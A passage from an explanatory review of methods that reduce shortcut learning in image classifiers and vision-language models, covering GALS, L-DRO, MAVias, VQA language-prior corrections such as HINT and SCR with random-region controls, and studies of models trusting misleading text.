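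Their best evidence that the words matter comes from changing the task. They kept the training images and labels of the harder version, but replaced the bird phrases with ones such as "a photo of a landscape" and scored the classifier on recognising the background. Worst-group accuracy was 72.9% with ordinary training and 80.2% with GALS. A landbird over water needs opposite answers in the two tasks, so the penalty should not have helped with both if the words didn't matter.

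But besides changing the phrases for the background task, Petryk and colleagues relabelled the validation images, which they used to choose between models, and lowered $\lambda$ to 1,000. The relabelling seems to have mattered even without GALS. Ordinary training averaged 69.8% on birds and 86.8% on backgrounds, which no single model could do. The two tasks have opposite answers on half of the test images, so one model's two averages can add up to at most 150%, and these add up to 156.6%. The validation images also show each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so choosing by validation accuracy favours models that ignore the background, even without group labels.

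Petryk and colleagues measured how often the most influential point in the image fell on the bird. On the harder version, this happened in 59.3% of images for GALS, 46.5% for ordinary training and 26.0% for ABN. The measure is an imperfect guide to shortcut use, since ABN had better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training even though its most influential point fell on the bird much less often.

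GALS also helped on datasets where nobody had deliberately added a bias. On noisy photographs of five meat dishes, guiding the model with the phrase "a photo of meat" raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%. When the model classified apparent gender in everyday photographs, "a photo of a person" raised accuracy on women from 66.8% to 74.2%, but accuracy on men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%. The gap narrowed partly because the model mistook more men for women (11.8%, up from 6.2%).

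GALS can only work if the shortcut and the relevant evidence occupy different pixels. Petryk and colleagues give the example of predicting a person's age when the shortcut is race, which no map could separate from age. GALS also depends on CLIP locating the object. When CLIP's map misses the bird, the trained classifier tends to miss it too.

### Coloured digits and corner patches

*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) applied a similar idea to two sets of handwritten digits with built-in shortcuts. DecoyMNIST has a grey patch at the edge of each picture that reveals the digit. ColorMNIST gives each digit its own colour in training and reverses the colours in the test, so a model that relies on colour gets almost every test digit wrong.

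Yang and colleagues made their maps with WeCLIP+, a vision-language model that marks the region matching a text, and used the single word "digit". They scale the classifier's own attention map $S$ and the text-derived map $M$ so that each sums to 1, then penalise the divergence between them:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{p} S(p)\,\log\frac{S(p)}{M(p)},$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels. GALS only discourages sensitivity outside the marked region, whereas this loss is zero only when the classifier spreads its attention exactly as the map does. For the first 11 to 13 of 30 passes through the data, the network trains on this loss alone and doesn't classify digits at all. After that it trains on both losses together.

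| | ColorMNIST | DecoyMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1% | 52.8% |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| CDEP | 31.0% | 97.2% |
| Concept distillation | 50.9% | 98.9% |
| Text-derived maps | 64.9% | 96.2% |

The three methods in the middle rows rely on people to specify what matters, either as regions or as example concepts. On DecoyMNIST, the text-derived maps came within three points of these methods with much less manual work. People still supplied knowledge of the shortcut by including "corner", "patch" and "corner patch" in the background prompts, so that WeCLIP+ would separate the patch from the digit.

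On ColorMNIST the colour belongs to the digit itself, which probably explains why Right for the Right Reasons did no better than ordinary training. A map of the whole digit should have the same problem, so Yang and colleagues processed the maps to keep only a thin band along the digit's outline. The 64.9% therefore reflects both the word "digit" and a human decision to favour edges, and they report no result without that step. Digits in these datasets also sit near the middle of the picture, so a fixed blob in the centre would have been a natural control, but they don't report one.

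### Making image features neutral between two descriptions

A map also helps little with CelebA's shortcut, because cues to gender are spread across the face and hair. L-DRO instead passes the image's embedding through an adapter, a small two-layer network whose output has the same length as its input. It then classifies hair colour in the usual zero-shot way, by comparing the adapted embedding with "a photo of a blond hair people" and "a photo of a not blond hair people" (Pang and colleagues' wording). Training changes only the adapter, not CLIP's encoders.

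Training uses no hair or gender labels. It needs images and a pair of debiasing texts that describe the two sides of the shortcut, here "a photo of a male people" and "a photo of a female people". L-DRO converts the adapted embedding's similarities to these texts into probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and computes their entropy,

$$H(p) = -p_1\ln p_1 - p_2\ln p_2.$$

If the embedding suggests a man, the split might be 0.9 to 0.1. The entropy is then 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. An even split has an entropy of 0.693, the highest possible with two options. Raising the entropy makes the embedding more neutral between the two descriptions.

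An adapter could achieve that trivially by turning every image into the same neutral embedding, which would destroy the information about hair as well. The loss therefore includes a consistency term, which rewards the adapter for staying close to CLIP's original embedding $I(x)$:

$$L = 1 - H(p) - \eta\,\cos\big(I(x), A(I(x))\big).$$

Here $A$ is the adapter and $\eta$ weights the consistency term, with a default of 0.2. An unchanged embedding with a 0.9 to 0.1 split has a loss of 1 − 0.325 − 0.2 = 0.475. If the adapter makes the split even and the cosine similarity to the original falls only to 0.95, the loss drops to 1 − 0.693 − 0.19 = 0.117.

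Pang and colleagues compared L-DRO with other ways of training an adapter on the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. One of these, $\chi^2$-DRO, concentrates on the images with the highest loss.

| | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 85.2% | 70.6% | 66.1–74.8% | 39.6–56.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.3% | 44.2% | 83.3% | 59.7% |
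| $\chi^2$-DRO | 87.4% | 72.0% | 79.3% | 59.3% |
| L-DRO | 83.6% | 79.2% | 77.6% | 64.8% |

On CelebA, L-DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy but left worst-group accuracy much lower. L-DRO's worst-group accuracy also varied less across runs than $\chi^2$-DRO's, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points compared with 9.6.

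The Waterbirds result is weaker. The table gives ranges for zero-shot accuracy on this dataset because it depends on the wording. Pang and colleagues list L-DRO's results with this version of CLIP for six pairings of class and debiasing texts. The highest worst-group accuracy among them is 61.9%, so it's unclear where the 64.8% comes from. Both figures are below the 73.1% that Petryk and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and no debiasing, which suggests that CLIP's fixed features limit what an adapter can do on Waterbirds.

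L-DRO also removes less information about gender than its aim suggests. The split between "male" and "female" depends only on the difference between two similarities, so evening it out neutralises just one direction in the embedding space, and traces of gender in other directions, such as signs of a beard, can remain. When Pang and colleagues trained another adapter on the debiased features in the ordinary way, using hair labels, worst-group accuracy was 45.3%, about the same as the 44.2% without debiasing, apparently because training on the biased labels had brought the shortcut back.

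### How much the wording matters

The same shortcut can be described in several ways, and L-DRO's results on CelebA depend heavily on the choice:

| Debiasing texts | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 85.2% | 70.6% |
| female / male | 83.6% | 79.2% |
| female / not female | 88.8% | 65.0% |
| male / not male | 89.4% | 37.8% |
| female / not female and male / not male | 89.9% | 60.7% |

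Only one of the four descriptions helped. The other three lowered worst-group accuracy below that of zero-shot CLIP, and "male / not male" cut it to 37.8%. One possible reason is that both texts contain "male", so the difference between their embeddings may have more to do with negation than with gender. But for age, combining two negated pairs, "old / not old" and "young / not young", worked best, with 84.3% in the worst group. "Old / young" reached 74.5%, barely above the zero-shot 73.5%. The near-synonyms "adult / juvenile" and "mature / immature" reached 79.1% and 71.2%.

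The wording of the classes matters as much. Dropping the first "a" from "a photo of a blond hair people" lowers zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 70.6% to 61.1%, a bigger change than L-DRO's gain. With a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, L-DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 64.5% to 79.7%, but a different class wording reached 77.9% without training. A better prompt may therefore provide part of the apparent benefit of debiasing.

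Good wording is hard to find without group labels. Pang and colleagues used their group-labelled validation set to choose the training settings and the stopping point, and average accuracy would have been a poor substitute. In the table above, only the debiasing texts with the lowest average accuracy help, while those with the highest leave the worst group at 60.7%.

Class names can also contain the shortcut. In their study of 194 models, Sarridis and colleagues left "urban" and "country" out of their UrbanCars prompts because those words describe the backgrounds as well as the cars. They used types such as "sedan" and "jeep" instead. "Waterbird" and "landbird" have the same problem. L-DRO's debiasing texts for Waterbirds are based on "water" and "land", so making the image features neutral between the two could remove some of the information needed to match images to the class texts.

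*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how shortcuts affect zero-shot classification and uses the analysis to select prompts, without changing the model or specifying the bias. The paper reports better results than earlier zero-shot methods on four datasets and five models.

### Whether removing one attribute helps with another

Pang and colleagues also tested the effect of debiasing texts that describe the wrong attribute. In the table below, the task is always to classify hair colour. The middle column gives the result for the worst group when the groups are divided by gender, and the right-hand column gives it when they are divided by age.

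| Attribute in the debiasing texts | Worst group by gender | Worst group by age |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 70.6% | 73.5% |
| Gender | 79.2% | 69.4% |
| Age | 69.5% | 84.3% |
| Attractiveness | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| Straight or wavy hair | 67.7% | 72.1% |
| Gender and age together | 78.9% | 81.2% |

Removing age information left worst-group accuracy by gender at 69.5%, no better than zero-shot, and removing gender information did not help with age. Anyone using L-DRO therefore has to know which shortcut to name. However, removing attractiveness information helped considerably with age, perhaps because people's ratings of attractiveness in these photographs depend partly on age. Removing gender and age together worked almost as well as removing each alone.

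These runs are close to an uninformative control, since only the words change while the loss and the type of adapter stay the same. If L-DRO worked by general regularisation, texts about straight and wavy hair should also have helped, but they did not. This is more direct evidence that meaning matters than the comparison between GALS and ABN. The evidence is weakened by the choice of gender and age texts, which were each the best of four wordings. The other three gender wordings did worse than the texts about wavy hair.

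### Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove shortcuts without anyone having to name them first. An image-tagging model with a vocabulary of 4,585 words tags each training image. A bird photograph might get the tags "bird", "branch", "green", "perch" and "tree". GPT-4o is then given the class name and the tags, and picks out the tags that describe the object itself. Its instructions give the example of a bee, for which "wing" is relevant and "flower" is not. MAVias treats every remaining tag as a possible shortcut.

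For each image, a CLIP-type text encoder turns the irrelevant tags into one embedding, using a sentence such as "a photo of branch, green, perch, tree". A small extra layer and the classifier's own final layer convert that embedding into class scores $z_{\text{tag}}$. During training, MAVias adds these to the scores that the classifier computes from the image:

$$z = z_{\text{main}} + z_{\text{tag}}.$$

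The classification loss applies to the sum of the tag and image scores, so the tags can account for whatever the surroundings predict, and training pushes the image classifier less to learn it. In a simplified case, a single score $z$ for "urban car" gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an urban car in a city street, the tags might contribute +3 and the image +1. The total of 4 gives a probability of 98.2% and an error of 1.8%. For an urban car beside a cow in a field, the tags might contribute −3. The total is then −2, which gives a probability of 11.9% and an error of 88.1%, so the unusual picture affects the training about 49 times as strongly. After training, only the image classifier is used.

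Another loss term, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\|z_{\text{main}}\| - \lambda\|z_{\text{tag}}\|)^2$, keeps either set of scores from dominating the other. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 93.7% to 89.4%. Sarridis and colleagues also checked that the tag scores capture the shortcuts in UrbanCars. Given only the irrelevant tags, the extra layer recognised 98.4% of urban cars in fully urban scenes and none of the ten urban cars in fully rural scenes.

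The 93.7% on Waterbirds exceeds the 88.7% of the best competitor that uses no bias labels and the 90.6% of group DRO, which uses them. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by 6.7 points when both the background and the second object were misleading. It fell by 40.1 points with JTT, a method that gives extra weight to images an initial model got wrong, and by 16.4 points with group DRO. The CelebA result is harder to interpret because the main text gives hair colour as the target and gender as the shortcut, while the supplement gives the reverse.

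MAVias should be most useful when nobody has listed a dataset's shortcuts, so it was also tested on ImageNet9, a set of nine broad ImageNet classes with no such list. On test images with randomly swapped backgrounds, it reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for ordinary training and 88.9% for the best competitor. On unaltered images, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.9% instead of 97.7%. In another set of tests, MAVias led by 10.7 to 35.2 points in the worst group, but this result is less convincing because Sarridis and colleagues built the groups from the tags that MAVias itself had found.

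The language model's judgement of relevance is a weak point. GPT-4o found between 72% and 79% of the relevant tags in handmade lists for three datasets. MAVias treated the missed tags as possible shortcuts, which discouraged the classifier from using real evidence. For Waterbirds, the most common "irrelevant" tags include "yellow", "brown" and "white", although a bird's colour can help to identify it.

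Some of the tests help show whether the meaning of the tags matters. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.1% with an apparently random 10% of the tag vocabulary and above 91% with 30% or more, so the tags have to cover the actual shortcuts. But replacing the CLIP-type encoder with BERT, a language model trained on text alone, only lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 91.7%. The method may mainly need a consistent code for which tags are present, rather than a shared space for images and text. Sarridis and colleagues did not shuffle the tags among images, which would have tested this more directly.

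*PRISM* (2025) looks for unnamed shortcuts without using any images. A language model receives only the class names and writes descriptions of scenes that combine each class with likely shortcuts. A learned projection then removes those shortcuts from CLIP's embeddings. Using only class names makes the method easy to apply to a new task, but it also limits the language model to associations that are common in general. The model might link waterbirds with water, but it cannot detect a coincidental association in one particular dataset.

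### Correcting images and text together at test time

*BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) makes its corrections when the model is in use instead of during training. For each test image, it separates the object from the background and makes small adjustments so that the prediction from the object alone agrees with the prediction from the whole image. It also moves the text embeddings of the classes towards their average to stop some class names from dominating.

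On Waterbirds, this raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 40.0% to 66.6%. SEraser, an earlier method that corrects only the image side, had already reached 65.3%, so the text correction can explain little of the gain. When two classes have text embeddings of equal length, moving both equally far towards their average cannot change which one is closer to an image. The gain was smaller on another model, BLIP-2, where worst-group accuracy rose from 28.2% to 35.5%, compared with 35.1% from simply masking the background, and average accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.3%.

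### Captions and demographic gaps in face analysis

In CelebA, gender is treated as a shortcut, but some classifiers have to predict gender, and the concern is that they make more mistakes for some groups, such as darker-skinned women. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) adds captions to the training of such classifiers. The method uses the two gender categories in the existing datasets and needs no labels for race.

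In the main version, the network learns two tasks at once. It predicts gender from the image, and a separate module combines the image with a caption and decides whether they match. Krishnan creates mismatched examples by captioning images with the wrong gender label. The total loss is the sum of the two classification losses. Another version merges the image and caption embeddings during training. At test time, when there is no caption, a small network predicts the caption's embedding from the image.

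Krishnan trained on CelebA and tested on three other face datasets, and reports less bias and higher accuracy across groups defined by gender and race than with earlier methods. However, the captions may not explain the improvement. If only the gender label is wrong in the mismatched captions, the model can detect a mismatch by recognising gender alone, so the matching task might work mostly as a second gender loss. Training with a second gender classifier and no text would test whether the captions add anything.

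## Using image regions to correct language bias in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model gives a short answer to a question about an image. Here the shortcut is often in the text, because the wording of a question can predict the answer without the image. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answer "how many" questions with "2", no matter what they are asked to count, and "what color is" questions with "white". Researchers call such tendencies language priors.

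Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, explain why models learn language biases so easily. In "What color are the bananas?", the words "color" and "bananas" and the answer "yellow" are the same every time they occur, while bananas and yellow things look different in every picture. A model that always answers "yellow" is right so often that training does little to make it use the image to tell whether the bananas are ripe.

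### A test with different common answers

Ordinary test sets hide the problem, because the answers that are common in training are just as common in the test. Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the VQA v2 dataset into VQA-CP v2 (CP stands for "changing priors"). They grouped the questions by their first few words and their correct answer, and put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. For example, the "What color is the" questions answered "white" may be in training, and those answered "black" in the test. Both sets still have the same kinds of image, and nearly all the words and answers in the test also occur somewhere in training.

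| | Ordinary VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 59.7% | 36.3% |

A network that never saw the image got 43.0% on the ordinary test, and every model did much worse on VQA-CP. The top row would be zero on VQA-CP if annotators had always agreed on the correct answers. Later models had the same problem. *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2022) found that LXMERT, a stronger model from 2019, fell from 73.1% on the ordinary test to 51.8% on VQA-CP. It also notes that the most common answer to "how many" is "2" in VQA-CP's training set and "1" in its test set.

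In VQA-CP, the common training answers for each question type are almost always wrong in the test set, so relying on them lowers a model's accuracy. A model can therefore raise its VQA-CP score by relying on them less, even if it becomes no better at using the image.

### Training a model to rely on marked regions

Selvaraju and colleagues' method, HINT, fine-tunes a VQA model called UpDn to depend on the image regions that people needed to answer the question. UpDn uses an object detector to propose regions, then weights them by their relevance to the question before choosing an answer. The human data come from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. Maps of the sharpened parts exist for 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the dataset.

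For each region $k$, HINT compares the average human attention inside the region, $E_{\text{in}}$, with the average outside it, $E_{\text{out}}$:

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k)+E_{\text{out}}(k)}.$$

A region with an average of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. HINT also computes the model's own sensitivity to the region, $\alpha_k$, by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The two kinds of score are on different scales, so HINT compares only their order. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of region pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to people. The loss is

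$$L = \sum_{(j,k)\in\mathcal{S}} |\alpha_j-\alpha_k| + \lambda L_{\text{task}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for answering the question and $\lambda$ is 10 for VQA. Suppose people looked at the bananas, but the model has a sensitivity of 0.5 to the fruit stand and 0.2 to the bananas. That pair adds 0.3 to the loss. If training raises the bananas above the stand, the pair adds nothing.

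Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the same ranking loss on UpDn's attention weights, which set how much each image region counts. This made the attention look more human, but the language bias remained because the later layers could still compute an answer without using the regions selected by attention. HINT applies the loss to gradients, which cover the whole path from region to answer. It reached 46.7% on VQA-CP, about 7 points above UpDn and 5.6 above the best earlier method built on the same model.

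A related method, SCR, comes from Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*. It needs only a division of the regions into important and unimportant ones, and it also looks at wrong answers. Writing $S(a,v)$ for the sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $v$, SCR penalises the model when either of these holds:

$$S(a_{\text{correct}}, v_{\text{unimportant}}) > S(a_{\text{correct}}, v_{\text{important}}),$$

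$$S(a_{\text{wrong}}, v^*) > S(a_{\text{correct}}, v^*).$$

Here $v^*$ is the region with the most influence on the correct answer. If someone in the picture is eating a banana and the model answers "hot dog", the second condition checks whether the banana region supports "hot dog" more strongly than it supports "banana".

### Reducing the weight of questions that need no image

RUBi, from Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, needs no marked regions. It adds a branch to the network that sees only the question. For every possible answer, this branch produces a number between 0 and 1, and together these numbers form a mask $m$. During training, RUBi multiplies the VQA model's answer scores $z$ by the mask:

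$$L = \mathrm{CE}(z\odot m,\ a) + \mathrm{CE}(z_Q,\ a).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $a$ is the correct answer, and $z_Q$ holds the answer scores of the question-only branch. The left-hand term trains the masked prediction, and the right-hand term trains the branch to answer without the image.

Suppose the VQA model gives "yellow" and "green" a score of 2 each, so each has a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. The branch has learned that bananas are usually yellow, and its mask is 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.1 for "green". Multiplying the scores by the mask gives 1.8 and 0.2. If the bananas are yellow, the loss falls to 0.18, and if they are green, it rises to 1.78. The unusual picture therefore affects training much more than the typical one. After training, the VQA model is used without the mask. MAVias, described in the previous section, later used the same idea with image tags in place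 of questions.

*A survey on VQA* (2021) reports that a model trained with RUBi had higher average accuracy on VQA-CP than UpDn, although the two models also combined image and question differently.

### Replacing the human regions with random ones

HINT and SCR seemed to show that people's knowledge of where to look can correct a language prior. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this with the kind of uninformative control that Petryk and colleagues did not run for GALS. They trained UpDn in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it with HINT or SCR on the questions that had human guidance. HINT's guidance came from the attention maps, and SCR's from people's written explanations of their answers.

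They then repeated the fine-tuning with different importance scores. In the "irrelevant" condition, they replaced each human score $S_h$ with $1-S_h$, so the regions that people had ignored counted as important. In the random conditions, they gave each region a random score between 0 and 1, which either stayed fixed or changed on every pass through the data. The figures are averages over five runs.

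| | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | Ordinary VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
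| SCR, fixed random regions | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| SCR, changing random regions | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |

Every version gained between 7.9 and 9.1 points on the VQA-CP test. The choice of regions changed the result by at most 0.2 points, and no difference between versions of the same method was statistically significant. The versions also tended to succeed on the same questions. HINT with human regions and HINT with fixed random regions were both right or both wrong on 90.9% of the questions.

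The human regions did have some effect on what the models relied on. Shrestha and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each model's sensitivities and the human scores. On VQA-CP it was 0.01 for UpDn, 0.10 for HINT with human regions and about 0.05 for HINT with random ones. For SCR, the correlation was oddly higher with irrelevant regions (0.06) than with human ones (0.03).

They also counted how many correct answers were badly grounded, meaning that the region with the most influence on the answer was not among the three most relevant ones. Each method did best on this measure with human regions, but 70.2% of HINT's correct answers and 80.2% of SCR's were still badly grounded.

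Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gains came from regularisation, which made the models forget the language priors. The accuracy figures support this for HINT and SCR as tested. They are weaker evidence about grounding in general, because a correlation of 0.10 means the human maps barely changed what the model relied on, and a method that changed it more might have had a different result.

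### Why a meaningless penalty helps on VQA-CP

The accuracy for each type of answer shows where the improvement came from:

| VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human regions | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human regions | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, fixed random regions | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |

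Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy is on yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in VQA-CP's training set, but "yes" is more common in its test set. UpDn learned to favour "no" and scored 41.1% on these questions, which is worse than random guessing. Suppose that 80% of the test answers are "yes". A model that always answers "no" scores 20%, one that answers at random scores 50%, and one that always answers "yes" scores 80%, although none of them uses the image. Any penalty that disturbs the model's fit to the training data can therefore raise its test accuracy by weakening its bias towards "no".

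Counting depends on the image more than most tasks do, because the model has to find the objects. If HINT and SCR had trained UpDn to use the image, accuracy on number questions should have improved, but it rose by less than two points at best. On questions that were neither number nor yes/no questions, UpDn trained with SCR scored 48.0% using human regions and 45.1% using fixed random regions. Random regions did better on yes/no questions, and the two differences cancelled out in the total. Shrestha and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so the evidence that human regions helped on the first group is only suggestive.

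The training accuracy and the results on ordinary VQA fit the same explanation. Training accuracy on VQA-CP fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On ordinary VQA, where the common answers still help in the test, every version was less accurate than UpDn. HINT lost less accuracy with human regions than with random ones, but SCR did not show this pattern. Fine-tuning on the whole training set slightly improved accuracy on ordinary VQA, which explains why HINT originally appeared not to reduce it.

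To test the explanation directly, Shrestha and colleagues built a penalty that contains no visual information at all. It trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, while the usual loss trains it to give the correct one:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0}).$$

$P$ holds the predicted probabilities of all answers, $A$ is the correct answer, $\mathbf{0}$ is a list of zeros, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats every answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test to 48.9%, higher than HINT's and nearly as high as SCR's. Ordinary VQA accuracy fell less, to 62.6%.

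The penalty pushes down hardest on the answers that the model already favours. Its gradient with respect to an answer's raw score is $\lambda$ times that answer's probability, so an answer at 90% is pushed down nine times as hard as one at 10%. But if training continued to the exact minimum with $\lambda=1$, it would halve all the probabilities, and the same answer would still come first. The gain therefore probably depends on stopping fine-tuning after the model's predictions have been disrupted but before they converge again.

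### Whether the test could have detected better grounding

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, accept that accuracy and grounding do not always go together, but attribute much of the mismatch to the tests. They define an answer as grounded only if the model infers it from the relevant parts of the image, which requires more than being able to point to those parts when asked. They also argue that a model needs both grounding and reasoning. A model may look at the right two objects and still fail to compare them, so better grounding does not necessarily raise accuracy.

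In a test that required both, no answer could be correct without good grounding. FPVG measures grounding by changing the image and comparing the model's answers. Grounding counts as good if the model keeps its answer when it sees only the relevant objects and changes it when it sees only the irrelevant ones. On GQA-CP-large, a test with changed answer frequencies like VQA-CP's, UpDn answered 44.6% of all questions correctly, 14.9% with good grounding and 29.7% with bad grounding. Two thirds of its correct answers therefore came without good grounding.

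On VQA-CP, they report that UpDn answered 36.2% of questions correctly with bad grounding and 14.2% correctly with good grounding. The sum exceeds UpDn's stated accuracy of 41.5%, probably because VQA scoring gives only partial credit for answers that few annotators gave. Either way, more of UpDn's correct answers came with bad grounding than with good. If models can answer so many VQA-CP questions without good grounding, a method that improves grounding might not score noticeably higher on the dataset.

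Reich and Schultz then built a test in which the answer depends on the relevant object. They took questions whose answer is the name of an object and changed that object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog or a bird. The wording stayed the same, so a model that answers from the wording gets most of these questions wrong. UpDn's accuracy was 16.3%, and it answered only 3.7% of the questions correctly with bad grounding.

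A training method called "Information Infusion" also helped. Object detectors make mistakes, so the object that a question asks about may be missing or misnamed in the model's input. Information Infusion ensures that the input contains accurate information about the relevant objects during training. This raised UpDn's accuracy on the changed questions from 16.3% to 64.4%, and three other models reached between 58.7% and 63.9%. On the unchanged questions, UpDn's accuracy only rose from 40.1% to 41.7%.

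This is the best evidence so far that correct visual information can teach a VQA model to use the image. But the inputs in this experiment were lists of objects rather than photographs, with each object represented by its location and word embeddings of its name and attributes. Both training and testing replaced the details of relevant objects with accurate ones, so the infused models were tested on inputs similar to those they had trained on. The experiment compared infusion with ordinary training, so it does not show what effect infusing accurate details about irrelevant objects would have had.

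### When text in the input contradicts the image

Large vision-language models can take in whole documents along with an image, so text can mislead them in another way. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten such models an image, a question and a short text that supported the correct answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. They used GPT-4o to write the supporting and misleading texts, and warned the ten models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

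To measure which source a model relies on, they asked it each question with only the image, then with only the text. When the two answers differed, they checked which one the model gave with both sources. The text preference is the share of these cases in which it gave the text-only answer, excluding cases where it gave a third answer. The table shows results on 1,000 ordinary VQA questions.

| | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with misleading text | Text preference |
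|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". It differs from the language priors in VQA-CP because the wrong answer comes from text given to the model, not from answers that were common in training. The models date from about 2024, so the percentages should not be taken to describe the leading models of 2026. The differences between models were already large, and good performance on ordinary questions did not predict resistance to misleading text. Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate with the image alone but lost 35 points, while Claude Sonnet started much lower and lost nothing.

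In a more practical test, models had to identify a website's brand from its screenshot and HTML code, which a phishing site can fill with misleading names. The accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell from 87.4% to 41.4%.

Asking a model to focus on the image made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8% when the prompt told it to focus on the text and 14.2% when it told it to focus on the image. Placing the text before the image increased the bias in the one model tested. Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training on far more pure text than image-text data, and support this with a mathematical argument that depends on simplifying assumptions.

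Fine-tuning worked better. The training set had only 1,000 examples, divided equally among text-only tasks, ordinary VQA, and VQA with supporting, misleading or irrelevant text. When the text was misleading, the correct answer still came from the image, so the model could learn from the image which texts to reject. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%. Its accuracy with no added text fell from 79.5% to 77.5%. With supporting text it fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so the model had also become somewhat less likely to use good text.

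The benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks. Averaged over the three kinds of text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on brand recognition and from 51.1% to 56.2% on questions about documents, but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on visual mathematics. Models trained without the text-only examples tended to reject all text, including text that was correct.

### Training only where the image adds information

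Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, address the same problem without writing misleading texts. They note that many examples used to train vision-language models can be answered without looking at the image. Even in a detailed description of a picture, words such as "the" and "of" depend on grammar rather than on the picture. Ordinary training gives these examples and words the same weight as those that do need the image.

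Their measure, visual information gain (VIG), compares how well a partly trained model predicts an answer with and without the image. For an answer $A$ made up of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $a_1,\dots,a_T$, a question $Q$ and an image $I$, it is

$$\mathrm{VIG} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log q(a_t\mid a_{<t},Q,I)-\log q(a_t\mid a_{<t},Q)\big],$$

where $q$ is the model's probability for the next token and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. To simulate a missing image, Lee and Hwang blur it heavily. In one of their examples, the answer describes a white cat sitting on the floor next to its bowl. The gain was 0.92 with a matching picture, 0.41 with a picture of a cat of another colour and −0.52 with a picture of a dog. For single words, the gain was 3.59 for "white", which means that the image made the word about 36 times as probable, and 0.03 for "the".

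The method keeps the 70% of image-based training examples with the highest gain. Within those examples, it computes the loss only on tokens whose own gain is at least as high as that of the lowest-ranked example kept. The other tokens remain in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them.

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, this threshold was −0.021, so a word like "the", with a gain of 0.03, still counts as "visually informative". In this case, the method mainly removes tokens that the image made harder to predict, which is a weaker filter than that phrase suggests. The model trained on 66% of the answer tokens. For LLaVA-1.5 13B, the threshold was 0.046 and only 21% of the tokens remained.

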